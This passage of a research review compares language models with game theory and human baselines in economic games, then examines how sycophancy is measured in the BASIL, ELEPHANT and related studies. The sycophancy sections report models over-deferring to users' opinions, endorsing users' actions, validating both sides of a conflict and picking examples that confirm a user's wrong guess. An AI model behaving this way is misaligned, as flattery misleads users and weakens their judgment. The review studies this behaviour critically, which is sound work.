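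Post-training affected the first contribution most, and raised it. In this game, post-training therefore moved models towards cooperation and away from the equilibrium, as one would expect if annotators reward cooperation. Shapira and colleagues found the opposite shift in single-round games.

Reasoning may also help less when the equilibrium requires choosing among actions at random, because a model can have the right probabilities and still sample from them badly, as the Gemini models did when guarding the four servers.

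### Theory plus a residual

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes a general explanation for the gap between people and models in games:

y_human = y_strategic + δ
y_LLM = y_strategic

Here y_strategic is the decision that theory prescribes, and δ is a residual that varies predictably with the situation. In the guessing game, for example, y_strategic is 0 and people's average δ is about 37. Teo argues that δ results from the shortcuts people use because they can't do all the calculations that theory requires. A model's training text includes the solutions to famous games, so the model can reproduce them without doing the calculations. In an unfamiliar game, the model would have a residual too, but its pattern would differ from people's.

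If this is right, improving models will not make them better stand-ins for people, because they already lack the part of human behaviour that theory leaves out. Researchers should then use them only where δ is small.

Teo, an independent researcher, supports the proposal with a review of fifteen studies, based largely on their abstracts. Many of the abstracts don't give the size of the difference between models and people, and some of the reviewed results contradict the proposal.

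The clearest case is the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps the most famous game, in which theory prescribes no cooperation. In a 2023 study by Brookins and DeBacker, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, so the model had a larger residual than people did, when it should have had none. In the same study, GPT-3.5 was also fairer than people in the dictator game, where one player decides how to split some money and the other has no say. Other studies in the review found that GPT-4 overbid in auctions for items of uncertain value, a well-known human mistake, and that models played the Battle of the Sexes poorly.

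Huang and colleagues also found that one model can be close to theory in one game and far from it in another, even when both games have standard solutions. GPT-4o scored 94 out of 100 in the guessing game and 11 in the Diner's Dilemma, in which friends who split a restaurant bill are each tempted to order the expensive dish.

Teo could reply that these models were too weak to find the solution, since the proposal separates a model's failure to reach y_strategic from people's departures from it. But then any deviation by a model can count as a lack of ability, which makes the proposal hard to refute. The choice of y_strategic is also flexible, because Teo allows level-k reasoning to replace Nash equilibrium where equilibrium is implausible. In the 11–20 game, the students' residual is large when measured from the equilibrium and much smaller when measured from level-k reasoning. The proposal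 is therefore testable only if the theory is chosen in advance.

Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were better than post-trained models at predicting people in long games, where history and retaliation matter most. This is a further problem for Teo's argument that next-token prediction leaves models without δ. Post-training may therefore have removed at least part of what models lack.

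Teo suggests testing the idea by describing the same game in at least five ways. People's residual should stay about the same, while the residual of a model that only imitates human answers from its training text should change with the wording. Teo also suggests comparing games against a named opponent with games against an anonymous group, and predicts that people will deviate from theory by at least half a standard deviation more against the named opponent.

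### What people think a model should do

A model that is more generous than theory predicts and than people are may still be doing what people approve of. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) measured approval in two economic games but did not test any model's behaviour.

In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated all 11 ways to split £10 in whole pounds in the dictator game, from −1 (very socially inappropriate) to 1 (very socially appropriate). Half of the participants rated splits chosen by a person, and the other half rated splits chosen by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

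Participants could earn an extra 50p if their rating matched the most common one in their group. This gave them a reason to report what they thought others would say, so the ratings measure perceived norms, which can differ from people's private opinions.

An equal split had the highest average rating whether a person or a model had chosen it. But for every split that gave the recipient £7 or less, participants rated the choice as less appropriate when a model made it than when a person did. The largest gap was 0.21, when the recipient got £4, which is about a third of the 0.67 between neighbouring points on the scale.

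The second experiment used the ultimatum game, in which people often reject low offers even though a selfish player would accept them. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,505 people in the US how appropriate it was to reject each offer. Overall, the ratings did not differ significantly between a model that rejected offers on someone's behalf and a person who did so. Participants found rejection significantly more appropriate when a model had made the offer than when a person had, but only for offers of more than half the money.

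Ratings of human players are an imperfect baseline for how much people approve of a model's behaviour. They would slightly overestimate approval of its choices as a dictator, but would be about right for its rejections.

Approval also differs from the other two baselines in the dictator game. A model that always gave £5 would make the most approved choice every time, but its distance from a selfish player, who gives nothing, would be 1. It would also differ from people, who don't all give the same amount. The approval ratings rank the 11 splits but don't supply a distribution of how often a model should choose each one.

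## Sycophancy judged by Bayes' rule and by human replies

Measuring sycophancy requires deciding how much a model should agree with its user. Suppose a user writes that the mole on her arm looks harmless, and the model becomes more confident that it is. The model may be flattering her, or it may be treating her view as evidence, since she has seen the mole and the model hasn't. An evaluator could judge the change by Bayes' rule or by what other people would do, and the two standards can give different results.

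### An invented example

Suppose a model assigns a claim a 60% probability. The user then says she believes the claim, and users like her are 1.5 times as likely to say this when a claim is true as when it is false. The odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Bayes' rule multiplies them by 1.5 to give 2.25, a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 69%.

The model moves to 75% instead. People who also start at 60% and hear the same opinion move to 80% on average.

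| | New probability | New odds | Weight given to the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 69% | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Model | 75% | 3 | 2 |
| People | 80% | 4 | 2.67 |

The model defers about 6 percentage points more than Bayes' rule prescribes and 5 points less than people do. It would therefore defer less if trained to follow Bayes' rule and more if trained to match people.

### How BASIL uses Bayes' rule

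*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a user's opinion moves a model away from the conclusion its own beliefs imply. In each case, the model is asked for several probabilities. In an invented negotiation, for example, the model might first put the chance of a deal at 50%. It then estimates how likely the buyer would be to raise her offer if the talks were going to succeed (say 60%) and if they were going to fail (20%). Finally, it estimates the chance of a deal given that she has raised her offer.

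If X is the deal and E is the higher offer, Bayes' rule requires the last answer to be

P*(X|E) = P(E|X)·P(X) / [P(E|X)·P(X) + P(E|not X)·(1 − P(X))]

which here is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 75%. If the model answers 80%, its error is 5 points. The researchers then ask the last question again, but with the user's belief that there will be a deal in the prompt. If the answer rises to 90%, the error is 15 points.

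To combine many cases, they square the errors, average the squares and take the square root. This *root mean square error* gives large errors extra weight. They then subtract the error without the opinion from the error with it to see whether the opinion made the model more or less consistent with Bayes' rule.

Because the opinion might also carry real information, Atwell and colleagues add a version in which a third party with a common first name holds it. If the model's probability shifts more when the user holds the opinion than when "Emma" does, the difference must come from who holds it. In the invented example, if the probability moved to 69% with Emma's opinion and 75% with the user's, the odds would be about a third higher with the user's.

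This control assumes that the user is no better informed than the third party. That seems fair in BASIL's tasks, where neither has special knowledge, but the opinion of the woman with the mole should count for more than that of a stranger who hasn't seen it.

The error measure gives users' opinions no weight, because the formula for P* includes the evidence E but not the opinion. If the target in the invented example was 60%, it would still be 60% after the user spoke, and a model that correctly moved to 69% would have an error of 9 points. An evaluator could fix this by also asking the model how likely the user would be to hold the opinion if the claim were true and if it were false.

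### What BASIL found

Atwell and colleagues used three tasks: predicting how a conversation such as a negotiation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether an action is acceptable in a given culture. The table shows results for six models when they stated each probability once, at a temperature of zero. The multipliers are converted from the published changes in log odds, assuming these use natural logarithms.

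| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion on the odds | Further effect if the opinion is the user's | Error with no opinion | Error with the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | × 0.96 | × 3.20 | 0.307 | 0.366 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | × 0.92 | × 1.87 | 0.293 | 0.330 |
| Mistral 7B | × 1.30 | × 1.42 | 0.454 | 0.422 |
| Phi-4 14B | × 1.20 | × 1.22 | 0.257 | 0.273 |
| GPT-4o-mini | × 1.38 | × 1.08 | 0.197 | 0.184 |
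| Claude Haiku 4.5 | × 1.09 | × 1.07 | 0.269 | 0.273 |

All six models gave the user's opinion significantly more weight than a third party's. If a model considered a claim 50% likely, this extra weight would raise the figure to 76% for Llama 1B but only to about 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models are small or inexpensive, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

The effect on error was less clear. Only the two Llama models became significantly less consistent with Bayes' rule when the user gave an opinion. When the researchers asked for each probability five times, GPT-4o-mini's error fell significantly, from 0.251 to 0.156.

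Atwell and colleagues explain that some models react too weakly to evidence, so a push from the user can bring them closer to the right answer by accident. They separate these cases from those in which the model had already overreacted, and report that sycophancy increased the error in the second group. But they count a case as sycophantic only if the model moved further in the user's direction. A model that has already overshot the right answer and moves further in the same direction must end up with a larger error, so only the size of the increase is informative.

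They also fine-tuned Llama 1B on the answers that had been most consistent with Bayes' rule. The model mostly learned to treat the user and a third party alike, by deferring to both. The effect of a third party's opinion rose from 0.96 to 1.93, while the further effect of the opinion being the user's fell from 3.20 to 1.13. Compared with no opinion at all, the user's view still more than doubled the odds.

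### How often people affirm one another

Most requests for advice don't involve a probability that an evaluator could check, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' replies with people's. It counts the replies that protect the asker's *face*, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that someone wants to maintain in front of others.

The main dataset has 3,027 questions about relationships, work and other personal matters, each with a human reply. GPT-4o labels each human and model reply as 1 if it shows a given behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A model's score is its average label minus the human average, so it is zero if the model shows the behaviour as often as people do. The labels matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

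| Behaviour | 11 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

The models include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and newer models may behave differently. The human figures matter most in the last row, where people accept the framing 60% of the time, which makes the models' rate of 88% seem less extreme.

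Cheng and colleagues had no human replies for another dataset, of 3,777 statements that rest on doubtful assumptions, and used a baseline of 50%, the rate expected by chance. The models failed to challenge the assumption 86% of the time, 36 percentage points above that baseline. The researchers also report results with a baseline of zero and let readers choose between the two, neither of which is based on human behaviour or a theory of good advice.

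A second team led by Myra Cheng counted how often replies endorse what the user did or plans to do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that people endorsed the action in 39% of replies to the same kind of advice questions, and that the rate for 11 models was "48% higher". This seems to mean percentage points, because the article also reports a gap from a human rate of zero, where a relative increase would be undefined. The models' rate would then be about 87%.

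In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that these rates exclude any reply that is neutral or endorses the action only implicitly, because annotators could not reliably tell the two apart. That left a median of 885 of the 3,027 advice questions per model. Models still endorsed actions more than people did when the researchers treated the excluded replies in other ways.

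### A human baseline of zero

Both teams also used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In the second study, models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 cases where the human rate was 0%.

That zero arises because the researchers kept only posts whose top-voted comment blamed the poster. The baseline therefore reflects the forum's consensus rather than the range of individual users' views. If a quarter of the forum's users disagree with a typical verdict, a model that imitated individual users perfectly would side with the poster 25% of the time and look sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings also hold with crowd workers' judgements as the baseline.

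If a test includes only posters who were in the wrong, a model can also score well by being harsh. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of ELEPHANT, included 2,000 posters whom the forum had cleared. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to give a one-word verdict, it excused only 18% of the posters the forum had blamed, the lowest rate of eight models, but it also blamed 47% of those the forum had cleared. GPT-4o excused 52% of the blamed posters and blamed only 5% of the cleared ones. Gemini's low rate of excusing posters therefore partly reflects a general tendency to blame.

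### Telling both sides that they are right

The final version of ELEPHANT includes a test that relies less on the human baseline. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. They then asked the models to judge both versions. In 48% of the conflicts, on average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

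This is close to a coherence constraint. Whatever its moral views, a model shouldn't say both people are in the right if only one of them can be. The human verdicts serve only to pick conflicts with a clear wrongdoer.

In their test, Cheng and colleagues assume that a person would back only one side of a conflict, but someone who read each account separately might be persuaded by both, especially if the wrongdoer's version left out the worst details. A model might also clear both sides because it is lenient towards everybody. If it cleared 70% of people at random, it would clear both sides in 49% of conflicts without favouring the user.

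BASIL's third-party control could help here, because a model that is lenient with everyone would also excuse strangers. Cheng and colleagues rewrote prompts in the third person, but as a possible remedy rather than a control, and their remedies had mixed results.

### What Bayes' rule would miss

Atwell and colleagues point out that their standard concerns coherence, not moral correctness, so a model with a bad prior can still pass. For example, a model might be 95% sure that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it moves to 97% when the user agrees, as its own probabilities require, it has no error under this standard, even though the user may eat the mushroom.

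Sycophancy can also distort a model's likelihoods. In the invented example, the model gave the user's opinion a weight of 2 when 1.5 was correct. If that weight reflects the model's actual estimate of its users' reliability, and it reports a likelihood ratio of 2 when asked, then 75% is what Bayes' rule requires. A model that treated its users as infallible could agree with them about everything and still be coherent. To detect this, the evaluator would need outside data on how often users are right.

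Bayes' rule also doesn't cover tone or tact. A model could praise a terrible business plan as visionary, correctly estimate its chance of success at 5%, and have no error under the rule. A kind way of giving bad news and a cruel one would be scored the same.

### What human replies would miss

People flatter too, so a model that flatters no more than they do can still do harm. In one of the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 801 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. The supportive reply made them more convinced they were right, and the effect did not differ significantly between those who thought a person had written it and those who thought an AI had.

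In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other as unjustified. People who talked to the supportive version rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better, which helps explain why preference training might encourage such replies. But the experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show whether the human rate of endorsement, or any other rate, is the least harmful.

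Human replies can also be too harsh. One of the Reddit replies in ELEPHANT tells a man who keeps asking a woman out that it "looks desperate and creepy". A counsellor might give him the same advice more gently, and a model that did so could score as sycophantic for validating his feelings. Reddit comments are also often short, which leaves little room for sympathy, so part of the gap between human and model replies may reflect length.

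It also matters who wrote the human replies. The advice dataset mixes Reddit comments with answers from professional columnists, and the first version of ELEPHANT notes that strangers on a forum may not advise people the way friends do. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026) raised questions about the study of endorsement. In their response, Cheng and colleagues accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect, because users treat an AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant or a neutral outsider. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict, and they consider it an open question whether close friends' replies would be closer to the models' or further from them.

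Even when the human baseline comes from the right people, an average can hide serious errors. A model that comforted every bully and scolded every victim would still score zero if it comforted as many users overall as people did.

Comparing a model's advice with human replies also doesn't show whether the model changes its factual answers under pressure. *Social Sycophancy* found that, of the models it tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic on social questions, while an earlier study by Fanous and others had found it the most sycophantic when users disputed its answers. GPT-4o had the reverse pattern.

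### A harm that both would miss

A model can mislead its user with replies that are true and not especially flattering. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with GPT-5.1 supplying more examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. If GPT-5.1 then offers 8-10-12, the example fits both the guess and the rule, so the user can't learn from it that the guess is too narrow.

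Suppose that only one in 50 sequences of even numbers goes up by two. A user who thinks the chatbot picked 8-10-12 at random should multiply the odds of the narrow rule, relative to the true one, by 50. But if the chatbot picked the sequence to fit the user's guess, it would have picked the same one under either rule, so the odds shouldn't change. The user applies Bayes' rule correctly but is wrong about how the sequence was picked, and so becomes more confident in the wrong rule.

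With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even sequences. More people dropped out of the random condition, which may account for some of the difference. BASIL would not detect this harm because it measures the model's stated probabilities, not its choice of examples. The comparisons with human replies would not detect it either, because they count validation and endorsement. A human baseline could detect it only if researchers also recorded which examples people choose for one another.

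### Applying both baselines to the same replies

None of these studies compares the same replies with both Bayes' rule and human behaviour. Atwell and colleagues collected no answers from people, and the advice questions used by both of Cheng's teams have no probabilities to check. The closest work is on other subjects. Vitali and Banaji's study of Bayesian hypocrisy used both baselines, but for stereotypes. A 2025 study by Linlu Qiu and others, cited by Atwell and colleagues, found that models' belief updates depart from Bayes' rule more than people's do.

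A combined study could put BASIL's questions to people as well as models, and ask each group how likely the user would be to hold the opinion if it were true and if it were false. The people would need to give their answers to the person who holds the opinion. On an anonymous form they would have nobody to please, so the human baseline would contain little of the flattery the study was meant to measure.
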